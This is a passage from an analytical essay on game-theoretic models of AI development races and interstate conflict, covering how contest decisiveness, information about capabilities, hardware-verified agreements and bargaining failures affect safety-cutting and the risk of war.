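The states are safest when none of them knows any state's capability, including its own. With μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, the formula for this setting gives no risk until k reaches about 4.8, and a risk of only 20% when k is infinite. A state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. It might be so far ahead that it doesn't need to cut, or so far behind that cutting won't help. Ignorance of capabilities therefore discourages risk-taking for the same reason that luck in the research does.

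Once a state knows its own capability, it takes more risks if it is weak and fewer if it is strong. In Armstrong and colleagues' version with two teams, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a state with capability 0.3 chooses safety of 0.16, and one with capability 1.2 chooses 0.63. The weak state knows it is likely to win only if its rival is weak too, so it has little reason to prepare for using the technology safely.

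Whether private or public information about capabilities is riskier depends on decisiveness (k). In a figure with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private information is riskier when k is below 6 and public information is riskier above that.

When information is public, states that learn they are far apart can relax, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect is very strong when k is high, because even a tiny improvement in performance could win the race. As k falls, close rivals quickly lose their reason to cut safety. The safety level of two equal states rises from 0 when k is infinite to 0.28 when k is 8 and 0.56 when k is 4. States with private information respond more slowly. Most of the rivals a state might face are clearly ahead of it or clearly behind, so a moderate fall in k doesn't change its prospects much.

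The risk also depends on the range of capabilities. Most of the danger comes from close races under public information and from weak winners under private information. A wider range makes both rarer, but it has a greater effect on weak winners, because a weak state is unlikely to win unless its rival is weak too. If capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, for example, two states have a 37% chance of being within 0.3 of each other, but only a 4% chance of both being below 0.3. When k is infinite and η is 0.9, raising μ to 4 reduces the risk to 21% with public information and 7.5% with private information.

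The crossover at 6 is therefore not a general threshold. According to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the two settings have almost exactly the same risk, about 49.5%, when k is infinite and μ is 1.44. If μ were slightly lower, private information would be riskier at infinite k, and at an enmity of 0.5 this would remain true up to a μ of about 1.67. (The condition that Emery-Xu and colleagues print for this limit puts the threshold at 2.84 when η is 0.9, which doesn't agree with the earlier formulas.)

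Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that governments should disclose their capabilities early, when research is still unpredictable, and that secrecy is safer in the final stages of a race or in a well-established field. This follows from their model for some values of μ and η. The advice would be hard to follow, because a government would need to know whether disclosure or secrecy was currently safer, and it couldn't make its rival forget what it had already disclosed.

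Armstrong and colleagues also find that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. With μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 20% to 68% if capabilities are unknown, and from about 49% to over 70% in the other two settings. The exception is a race with private information in which capability matters much more than cutting corners, because adding teams then makes the winner less likely to be a weak one that took few precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects, building trust to reduce enmity, and steering research towards methods in which taking risks gains little time. The last would reduce the advantage of cutting safety even if enmity stayed the same.

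### Do the historical cases fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical races. They expect a laggard to take high risks if capabilities are private and it believes it is far behind, or if capabilities are public and the race is close. They expect it to take low risks in the other two situations.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
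| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is the most detailed case, but it only partly fits. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. If fear of being behind caused the rush, this discovery should have slowed it, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. These figures also don't measure how carefully it built them.

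Sputnik, the first satellite, is better evidence that learning about a close rival can speed up a race. The American satellite programme had been delayed before the Soviet launch in October 1957. President Eisenhower then gave the programme priority, and the United States failed in a launch in December and succeeded in January. But Sputnik also ended the race to launch the first satellite. In the model, a laggard cuts safety to win a prize that is still available, whereas the United States sped up after losing one, perhaps because Sputnik had shown how much prestige was at stake.

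The two cases of low risk have other plausible explanations. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, got access to civilian nuclear technology and avoided international retaliation. They might have stayed out of a nuclear race for those reasons even if they hadn't known how far behind they were. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, but it isn't clear who the close rival was. The superpowers were far ahead of it, and its neighbours might not have raced simply because they couldn't have built a bomb.

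The evidence about decisiveness comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on the project then rose to 0.4% of GDP by 1944, and the government went ahead with the first test, Trinity, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more dangerous as it became more decisive.

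It is at least as likely that the scientists had simply learned that a bomb was possible. That would give a government more reason to race at any level of decisiveness, because effort is worth more when the government knows the contest can be won. The model can't represent this change, because one of its states always wins. The Trinity test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war, so competition with Germany can't explain those risks, whatever the value of k.

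The cases show that governments sometimes hurry when they fear a rival, which few people would dispute. They don't isolate the effect of decisiveness or test the crossover between public and private information.

### Models with fixed chances of winning

Other models of AI races have no parameter for decisiveness, so they need some other assumption about how going faster affects the chance of winning. The simplest is a single probability. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report that models two countries racing to build AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

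Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline pace therefore raises a country's chance by 0.5 − x. Both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did, when

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The inequality again multiplies the effect of going faster on the chance of winning by the size of the prize. When Abraham and colleagues describe the condition in words, they often compare the first-mover advantage with the risks, which leaves out the effect of going faster on the chance of winning. If accelerating barely changed who won, even an enormous prize wouldn't create a dilemma.

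Deriving the probability x from a contest, instead of fixing it, shows how the countries' incentives depend on the decisiveness parameter m. Suppose accelerating doubles a country's effort, A − B is 100 and c is 30. In the ratio form, x is 0.33 if m is 1 and 0.06 if m is 4. The gain from accelerating alone is 16.7 in the first case and 44.1 in the second. Only the second gain exceeds c, so only the second case is a prisoner's dilemma. In the first, neither country wants to be the only one to accelerate, but each would accelerate if it expected the other to, because one country's acceleration is enough to cause the whole cost c and a second country's adds no further risk.

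Abraham and colleagues also analyze a version that lasts many rounds, with a fixed chance in each round that the technology arrives. Both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress while they wait. If the technology is unlikely to arrive soon, those earnings matter more than the final prize, and restraint can last if it earns more than acceleration in the meantime. In the example with m = 4, the baseline pace has to earn at least 1.6 more per round than acceleration for restraint to last if the chance of arrival is 10% per round, and at least 14.1 more if it is 50%. In this version, acceleration changes who is likely to be first but doesn't bring the technology any sooner, so the model leaves out one of the main reasons people worry about racing.

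*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow most if they cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root finds that the incentives to compete strengthen when AI breakthroughs could produce "wonder weapons", and that cooperation may become possible when risks such as misuse or loss of control accumulate. Because a prisoner's dilemma assigns payoffs directly to each pair of policies, those payoffs already include both the value of winning and any effect of small leads on the chance of winning.

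*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races in which states learn about a technology over time, gives luck a separate role. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The state that deploys the more powerful version always gets the first chance to win, as if the contest were infinitely decisive. But its attempt may fail harmlessly or cause a disaster, each with a fixed probability. If it fails harmlessly, the other state gets a chance.

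Suppose the leader's most powerful version has a 5% chance of failing harmlessly, the laggard's has a 50% chance, and each has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both states deploy these versions, the leader wins 75% of the time in that period and the laggard only 1.5%. How decisive the contest looks depends on how reliable each version is. If the leader's version also had a 50% chance of failing harmlessly, the laggard's chance of winning would rise to 15%, even though the leader was just as far ahead.

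Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of the result for two states with public capabilities. A laggard with a reasonably effective technology and strong enmity toward its rival may deploy too early because it expects to lose if it waits. Catching up improves its chances later, which gives it more reason to wait. In the contest model with public capabilities, each state chooses its safety once and can't wait to learn more, so being close only increases the temptation to cut corners. Stafford and colleagues also find that the close race is more dangerous if enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly far behind.

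Their other surprising result is that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In an example with enmity at 0.3, states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is slightly higher, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. A safety improvement that lowered the chance from 18% to 16% could therefore lead a state that would have waited to deploy its most powerful version instead. Larger improvements still reduce the risk, because once states always deploy their most powerful versions, they can't become any less cautious.

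Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2020 model by Naudé and Dimitri of a race within one country, in which government purchasing and taxes on development can encourage cooperation and reduce risk. The model assumes that each competitor's research capability is common knowledge. Policies like these mostly change what competitors gain by winning, so they should work best when the danger comes from the prize rather than from the importance of small leads.

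### Breaking an agreement

Two states that have agreed to develop AI cautiously face a similar choice whenever one of them could secretly break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this choice to assess agreements that use devices on AI chips to verify what the chips are doing. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an unrestricted race is worth U. Once one state breaks the agreement, the other joins the race, which ends in catastrophe for both with probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability w. Losing is worth 0, the same as catastrophe, so neither state gains by breaking the agreement if

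$$U(1-d)\,w < 1$$

For example, Aarne and Petrie suggest that U might be at most 1.5 and d at least 10%. The agreement is then stable as long as w stays below 0.74, which they think good verification could achieve. But if winning were worth 2, w would have to stay below 0.56.

If d is high enough, the agreement is stable even if the violator is certain to win. The inequality puts this threshold at 1 − 1/U, which is one-third when U is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give it as 1/U, which would be two-thirds.)

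The probability w replaces the decisiveness parameter m, but it also depends on how large a lead the violator can build before its rival finds out. To win 74% of the time, the violator would need 2.9 times its rival's effort if m were 1, but only 1.3 times if m were 4. If the violator's effort doubled every six months while its rival's stayed constant, it would reach those leads after about nine months and a little over two months, respectively. An inspection system that finds violations within six months would therefore be good enough if m were 1, but much too slow if m were 4. Estimating w directly requires a judgement about decisiveness, even if the model has no parameter for it.

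Assuming that losing is as bad as catastrophe means setting enmity to its maximum of 1. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. If a state valued losing at 0.3 instead of 0, the highest stable value of w would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. Lower enmity therefore makes this agreement slightly less stable, although it makes equal rivals more careful in the contest model. The effects differ because the payoff from keeping the agreement stays at 1, so making defeat less bad only makes starting a race more attractive.

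The type of agreement also affects w. If an agreement only verifies what states do, both states keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so the victim of a violation can respond immediately. This keeps w close to one half, but if the agreement collapsed, a very fast and dangerous race could follow. If controls built into the chips enforce the rules, the agreement is harder to break. But a state that got around the controls could race while its rival's chips were still restricted, which might give it a much larger advantage.

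A state that is already ahead may not want to join the agreement. With U at 1.5, a leader that expects to win an unrestricted race 80% of the time would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions to make the agreement more valuable to the leader. The size of the concessions needed depends on how much the lead improves the leader's chance of winning, and therefore on decisiveness.

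## Working out whether rivals fight

The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without fighting directly. A contest model can explain the arming, but it needs another step to explain war, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have kept. They could avoid this destruction by agreeing beforehand to something like the outcome they expect from a war. An explanation of war therefore has to show why rivals can't find such an agreement or can't trust each other to keep it.

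### Why some settlement beats fighting

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives an example in which two states bargain over $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better under any division that gives each more than $30.

More generally, let V be the stakes, p A's chance of winning, and c the cost of war to each side. A prefers a settlement to war if it gets more than pV − c_A, and B prefers one if A gets less than pV + c_B. The settlements that both prefer are those in which

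$$pV - c_A < \text{A's share} < pV + c_B$$

The width of this range is the combined cost of war, whatever p is. Decisiveness changes p, which moves the range but doesn't close it. If V is 100, war costs each side 20, and A makes 60 of the 100 units of effort, A can expect to get between 40 and 80 when m is 1. When m is 4, A can expect at least 63.5 and might get all 100. A more decisive contest gives the weaker side a much worse settlement but doesn't by itself cause a war.

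The argument assumes that the rivals agree on their chances, that neither enjoys gambling, and that they can divide the prize. The last assumption could hold even if an AI race would give the winner everything. Fearon thinks that few issues are truly indivisible, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or even draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts. A state that controlled the most powerful AI could share the income from it, or access to it. A concentrated prize is therefore not enough to cause a war, although the weaker state would have to trust the stronger one to keep sharing.

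Rivals with no authority above them often can't trust each other in this way. A settlement that would benefit both can still fail because striking first is too tempting, because one side expects to be weaker later, or because living with an armed rival costs too much.

### When striking first pays

Fearon compares states that could gain by striking first to two gunslingers. Each would rather leave the other alone than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them cooperate, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate later.

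The first-strike advantage, f, measures this temptation. If A wins with probability φ + f when it attacks first and φ − f when B does, attacking first is worth (φ + f)V − c_A to A and (1 − φ + f)V − c_B to B. A settlement has to give each side at least that much. Adding the two amounts together gives V + 2fV − c_A − c_B, which is more than the stakes themselves if

$$2fV > c_A + c_B$$

When this condition holds, every division leaves at least one side wanting to attack. Fearon derives the same condition with the stakes set to 1.

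For example, let f be 0.04 and the cost of war 5 for each side, with the two sides otherwise evenly matched. If V is 100, the side that attacks first wins 54% of the time, so attacking is worth 49, and an even split, which gives each side 50, keeps the peace. If V is 200, attacking is worth 103 to each side. Together they would need 206 to stay at peace, but there is only 200 to divide. Peace fails once V exceeds 125, even if the weapons stay the same.

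Neither decisiveness nor the side advantage appears in this condition. The stakes matter because they multiply the attacker's extra chance of winning while the costs of war stay the same. If the costs had doubled along with the stakes, peace would still have been possible.

Decisiveness can still affect whether rivals fight by changing f. Suppose the sides are equally strong and a surprise attack destroys a tenth of the victim's forces. The attacker then wins 52.6% of the time if m is 1 and 60.4% if m is 4, so f is 0.026 or 0.104. With stakes of 100 and costs of 5 for each side, war follows only when m is 4. An analyst who knows only what a strike would destroy therefore needs to know m as well, unless they already know how much striking first improves a side's chances.

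The condition applies only if "offensive advantage" means that attacking improves a side's chances. Fearon shows that if attacking is merely cheaper than defending, the range of settlements shrinks but this trust problem doesn't arise. New weapons might also be "decisive" in the sense that they make total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely. States that care most about survival could then value war less, which would make peace easier.

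Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have believed that striking first was extremely valuable, but the same military technology had existed earlier, when they were at peace. The advantage of striking first became a concern only late in the crisis, and leaders always had to weigh it against the political disadvantages. Fearon thinks such advantages more often make other problems worse by leaving less room for a settlement. In the example with stakes of 100, the range of safe settlements is 2 units wide, compared with 10 if there were no gain from striking first.

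### When a rival is growing stronger

A state might also start a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon thinks this motive is more common than fear of an immediate attack, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way.

Decisiveness is central here because it determines how much a rival's growth changes its chance of winning. If a rival grows from parity to 1.5 times a state's strength, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% when m is 1, and to 83.5% when m is 4.

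The growing state, A, has good reason to offer concessions so that B doesn't attack while A is still weak. To see why these may not be enough, suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in the current period and in every later one. The later prizes are together worth 3 to each state today. If they fight, the winner gets everything from then on, and B bears a cost of 0.1 in the current period and every later one. They are equally strong now, and A's chance of winning will rise to p₂ next period and stay there.

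If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning a total of 4 and bears a total cost of 0.4, so its expected payoff from war is 1.6.

If B keeps the peace, the best A can do is to let it have the whole of the current prize, which is worth 1. From the next period on, A will give B only just enough to stop it from fighting. B would then win a war with probability 1 − p₂ and pay 0.1, so it gets 0.9 − p₂ per period. Peace is therefore worth at most

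$$1 + 3(0.9 - p_2) = 3.7 - 3p_2$$

B attacks if 1.6 is more than this, which means that p₂ is above 0.7. In the ratio form, a state with 1.5 times its rival's strength has odds of 1.5 to the power m, so the condition becomes

$$1.5^m > \frac{0.7}{0.3}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m > 2.1 \text{ approximately}$$

| Decisiveness (m) | A's later chance of winning | Best peace A can offer B | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
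| 1 | 60.0% | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 77.1% | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 83.5% | 1.19 | 1.60 |

When m is 3 or 4, A would like to promise B a bigger share later, but B has no reason to believe it, because A would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger. The two states agree completely about their present and future strength, so better intelligence wouldn't help. Fearon points out that B attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace later, not because it expects A to attack. His example is the war over Kuwait, which he thinks the United States fought to prevent the rise of an oil power with great bargaining leverage, not to prevent an invasion of its own territory.

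The stakes matter much less in this example than in the one about striking first. If the prize were twice as valuable and war cost the same amount, the threshold for m would fall only from 2.1 to 1.9. Even if war cost nothing, B would attack only if m were above 1.7. But if war cost B more than 0.25 per period, B would never start a preventive war, because even if m were infinite, B would do better to take the whole prize now and get nothing afterwards.

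How quickly power shifts matters at least as much as decisiveness. With equal strength today, a future worth F and a war cost of c per period, B attacks if A's chance of winning will rise by more than

$$\frac{0.5 + c}{F}$$

With F at 3 and c at 0.1, this is 20 percentage points. If A grew by the same amount in roughly a third of the time, it would have less time to make concessions, and F would be about 9. A rise of 6.7 percentage points would then be enough, and B would attack at any m above about 0.7. In a field where capabilities change within months, a preventive war might therefore be rational even if a small lead didn't matter much.

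Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power also explain why first-strike advantages are dangerous. The same mechanism operates when rivals bargain over something that affects their future power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips could have this effect in an AI rivalry. A state that gave up some of its chips to keep the peace would be weaker when its rival next made a demand, so the concession itself might cause the shift in power that makes agreements fail.

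### When peace costs too much

A settlement avoids the damage of war, but the rivals must still arm against each other in every later period. A war might remove one of them permanently and let the other stop arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that this can make war rational even when neither side is growing stronger and both know everything relevant.

Skaperdas gives a simple example with two periods. There are 100 units to divide in each, and each side has to spend 20 on arms. If they settle, each gets 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, the war destroys 20 units and each gets 20 on average. The loser is then eliminated, and the winner has all 100 units in the second period without arming, so each side's average payoff for that period is 50. Compared with settling, war leaves each side 10 worse off on average in the first period and 20 better off in the second, so war is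 the better choice if the second period counts for more than half as much as the first.

In this example the arms bill is fixed, but in a contest model it depends on decisiveness. Suppose the prize is 100 per period, the future is worth three periods, and a war would permanently destroy 30% of the prize. If the rivals settle by dividing the prize according to their chances of winning, each spends 25m per period on arms. They have already paid for the current period's arms, so only future arming affects the choice. A settlement is worth

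$$50 + 3(50 - 25m) = 200 - 75m$$

to each side. A war gives each an even chance of getting 70 in the current period and the same in a future worth three periods, for an average of 140. War therefore pays if m is above 0.8. At m = 0.5 a settlement is worth 162.5, but at m = 1 it is worth only 125.

Dividing the current prize differently wouldn't prevent the war, because one side's gain would be the other's loss, and their combined payoff from peace would still be lower than from war. An agreement to arm less would prevent the war, but only if each side could trust the other to keep the agreement. The size of the prize doesn't affect the threshold, because both spending on arms and the damage from war rise in proportion to it.

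The threshold of 0.8 is sensitive to the other assumptions:

| Change in assumptions | War pays if m is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| The rivals split the savings from avoiding war equally | 1.14 |
| The winner still has to spend half as much on arms as before | 1.07 |
| The damage lasts for only one period | 0.20 |

Garfinkel and Skaperdas use the equal split of the savings. This rule raises the threshold because part of each side's share no longer depends on its arms, so both arm less. They also assume that m is at most 1 and that the future counts for no more than the present. Under these assumptions, war can be worthwhile only if it destroys less than 20% of the prize.

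The most doubtful assumption for AI powers is that the winner would have no rivals left. After a war between the United States and China, other states would still have nuclear weapons and AI programmes, and the loser might be able to rebuild. Skaperdas suggests that the conquests of leaders such as Alexander, Napoleon and Hitler were gambles of this kind, but notes that many less famous people tried the same thing and lost.

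*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that each decide, in every period, how large a force to keep and whether to use it against the other. Arms deter attacks, can be used to take territory, and influence how the states resolve other disputes. Peace lasts only if both states have enough arms to deter an attack, which limits how far they can safely disarm.

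Greater decisiveness can raise the amount of arms needed for deterrence. Suppose two states agree to keep equal forces, but either could secretly add 10 units and would attack if this gave it more than a 60% chance of winning. In the ratio form, each state needs at least 20 units to make the agreement safe if m is 1, and about 94 if m is 4. An arms limit that works in a noisy contest could therefore be too low to prevent an attack in a more decisive one. Timing may also matter, since in Fearon's earlier model of an arms race between two similar states, an earlier departure from the expected build-up was more likely to lead to conflict.

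Heavy arming can also make peace less attractive. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe use the payoffs from Fearon's model to study this. (In their paper, the letter m stands for offensive advantage, not decisiveness.) Suppose each state has an income of 1 per period, and the issues in dispute are worth 0.5. The winner of a war also gains territory worth 0.5 per period but bears a cost of 0.2 per period, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. If each state spends 20% of its income on arms, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 58.8%. If each spends 40%, the threshold falls to 47.9%. A state might therefore attack even when it was more likely to lose than to win, because keeping the peace required so much spending on arms.

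Bressler, Trager and Dafoe conclude that a large increase in offensive advantage can sometimes leave states better off, by replacing a costly peace with a quick war that unites them. The main examples are the unifications of Japan around 1600 and of China in 221 BC. Relying on this result would be risky, because governments often expect wars to be much shorter than they turn out to be. Bressler and colleagues list several such mistakes, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980.

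### When strength is uncertain

In all these cases the rivals know their chances of winning. If they disagree about those chances, a war can start even if every settlement would be kept. In Fearon's example with $100, each side would value war at $80 if it felt certain to win, so no division of the money could satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational states with the same information shouldn't disagree, so each must know something the other doesn't. They could try to share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. A state may also have to keep real strengths secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan couldn't have convinced Russia of its chances without revealing how it planned to win.

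Higher decisiveness makes a disagreement about strength more likely to lead to war. Suppose two states are bargaining over 100, war would cost each of them 10, and each believes its own forces are 20% stronger than the other's. If the decisiveness parameter m is 1, each expects to win 54.5% of the time, so together they demand about 89 and can settle. If m is 4, each expects to win 67.5% of the time, so together they demand about 115 and at least one will choose to fight.

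Uncertainty can also undermine an agreement when the rivals have the same information. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources before either side knows how strong the rebels will be. Once both sides find out, either can reject the division and fight. The government may want to fight if the rebels turn out to be weak, and the rebels may want to fight if they turn out to be strong. Beyond a critical level of uncertainty, no division can guarantee peace.

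If two sides have equal expected strength and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the critical level is a 62.5% chance of winning. An even split of 100 units gives each side 50, which is also what a side with that chance of winning the remaining 80 would expect from fighting. No division can guarantee peace if a surprise could push either side's chance above this level. In the ratio form, reaching it would take an unexpected 67% lead if m is 1, but only a 14% lead if m is 4. A single improvement in training methods could conceivably give an AI laboratory a 14% lead.

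Taylor also finds that the government doesn't always guarantee peace when it could. As uncertainty rises from a low level, the government offers the rebels more to keep the peace. Above a certain point, it offers them less and accepts the risk of war. The sides in this model can't renegotiate after the surprise, whereas two governments usually can. The model therefore probably overstates the danger from a surprise that both sides can see. It applies better to a sudden breakthrough that one side could use before the other had time to respond.

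### Does a lead in AI make pre-emption rational?

Writers on AI often claim that a decisive lead would force a rival to act first. They usually call this pre-emption, which in studies of war means attacking because one expects to be attacked very soon. But their claims describe several different situations, each requiring different evidence.

| Why a state would act first | What has to be large |
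|---|---|
| To deploy a powerful AI system before its rival does | The effect of haste on who wins, and the gap between winning and losing |
| To destroy a rival's forces before they can attack | The first-strike advantage multiplied by the stakes, compared with the cost of war |
| To stop a rival that is pulling ahead | The size and speed of the shift in the chance of winning |
| To end an expensive race permanently | The arms bill, compared with the damage from war |

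An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the first kind of claim. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most important tasks. It argues that the first state to build AGI would gain such a large advantage that the United States and China each have an incentive to launch an unsafe system before the other does. The article calls this pre-emption, but the argument is about how far rivals cut safety. Neither state attacks the other, so the cost of war is irrelevant.

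The article says that a rational state would ignore the risk of catastrophe because both states share it, while only the winner gets the prize. This is true only if losing is about as bad as a catastrophe. A state that values winning at 1, losing at 0.3 and catastrophe at 0 would rather let a careful rival win than launch a system with more than a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe. The size of the prize also doesn't show how much launching early would improve a state's chance of winning it.

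In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. This is an argument about preventive war rather than first-strike advantage, because the state fears what its rival will soon be able to do. Supporting it requires evidence of how far and how fast the rival's AI would change the outcome of a war, not just evidence that AI would make the rival much richer.

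A genuine first-strike argument would be that AI could help a state find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". This would raise the attacker's chance of winning and reduce its losses by preventing retaliation. The case for pre-emption would therefore be much stronger than if AI only improved a state's chances on the battlefield.

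In the same collection, Fearon replies that AGI is unlikely to make such a strike reliable. The attacker would have to carry out an extremely complex operation that it could never fully test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, find other ways to deliver them or keep its systems off outside networks. Second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate, would therefore still protect a state far behind in AI.

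The reliability of a first strike matters a great deal because retaliation would be so damaging. Suppose the stakes are 200 and a first strike always wins the war, but the attacker loses 5 even without retaliation. If enough of the victim's weapons survive, the attacker loses another 1,000 to retaliation. Attacking is better than splitting the stakes evenly only if the attacker is more than 90.5% sure of preventing retaliation. A rational government might therefore be unwilling to strike even with a system that found nearly every weapon.

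AI could also raise the value of winning without making war less destructive. This would make a first strike more tempting, because higher stakes increase the left side of the condition 2fV > c_A + c_B. But f can't exceed one half, so if the combined cost of war is greater than the stakes, some settlement is always safe from a first strike. A high enough cost also rules out preventive war, as in the example where B never attacks if war costs it more than 0.25 per period. Someone who believes winning the AI race would be worth almost any cost will still reject this argument, so the disagreement is partly about how bad losing would be.

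The reply also fails if an attack can leave each side with only small losses. Karl Mueller's paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues discusses cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations that a victim might not be able to trace. If each side lost only 1 from such an attack and the stakes were 100, a first-strike advantage of just over 0.01 would make every settlement unsafe. Pre-emption is therefore easier to justify for covert sabotage of a data centre than for a war, provided the sabotage doesn't lead to one. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* similarly finds, in a model of conflict, that outside interventions make conflict more likely when they indiscriminately reduce the destructiveness of war.

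Mueller groups the ways to discourage attacks on AI projects into protecting the projects, threatening retaliation and offering rewards for restraint. In the contest model, protection reduces what an attacker can gain, the threat of retaliation increases what the attacker could lose, and rewards make peace more valuable. He also stresses that governments act on what they believe, so even if a successful first strike were impossible, war might still break out if one government thought its rival would soon be capable of one. Second-strike forces therefore keep the peace only if both sides believe those forces would survive an attack.

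Uncertainty about who will pull ahead can make a preventive war less attractive. In the earlier example with m at 4, B attacks if it is sure that A will become 1.5 times as strong as B. Suppose instead that B sees a 70% chance of this and a 30% chance that B will become 1.5 times as strong as A. B's chance of losing a later war is then 63.4%, which is below the 70% needed to justify attacking. To attack, B would have to be about 80% sure that A would pull ahead. AI progress is hard to predict, so a government might never be that confident.

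Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view of uncertainty in her paper in the collection. She argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states can't judge each other's capabilities or intentions, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Both views can be right, because the effect of uncertainty depends on who knows what. If two governments are equally unsure who will lead, neither has much reason to start a preventive war. If each has private reasons to think it is ahead, both may expect to win, and a high m makes their combined demands harder to satisfy. Sharing information about capabilities would help in the second case, but in the first it could show one government that it was about to fall far behind.

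## Putting a number on decisiveness for AI

Many predictions about arming, racing and war change at particular values of m. In the earlier example of a preventive war, the declining state attacks only if m is above about 2.1. Such a threshold is of limited use without a rough estimate of m. Economists have estimated m for battles by comparing the armies' strengths with the outcomes, but the estimates vary widely, and most of the data the method needs is missing for AI rivalry.

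### Estimates from battles

In the ratio form with a side advantage φ, the logarithm of A's odds of winning is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = m\,\ln\frac{x}{y} + \ln\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}$$

This is a straight line with slope m. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 contests when both sides make equal effort, and 86 of 100 when it makes twice B's effort. Doubling A's effort roughly quadruples its odds of winning, from 1.5 to about 6, so m is about 2. The estimate of φ is 0.6, A's share of wins at equal effort. In real data the effort ratio varies between contests, so economists use logistic regression, which finds the m and φ that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

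Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, applied this method to two sets of battles. The first contains 315 battles from what he calls seventeenth-century European wars, although about a third belong to the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. For these, he measured effort by the number of soldiers and allowed for differences between armies and between wars. The second contains 188 observations from the Second World War, compiled by Trevor Dupuy, for which he measured effort by the ratio of the two sides' "combat power". The last two rows of the table are calculated from his estimates, assuming the sides are otherwise equal.

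| | European battles | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of effort | Soldiers | Combat power |
| Estimated m | 0.70 | 3.42 |
| Standard error | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Chance of winning with twice the effort | 62% | 91% |
| Effort needed for a 90% chance | 22.7 times the rival's | 1.9 times the rival's |

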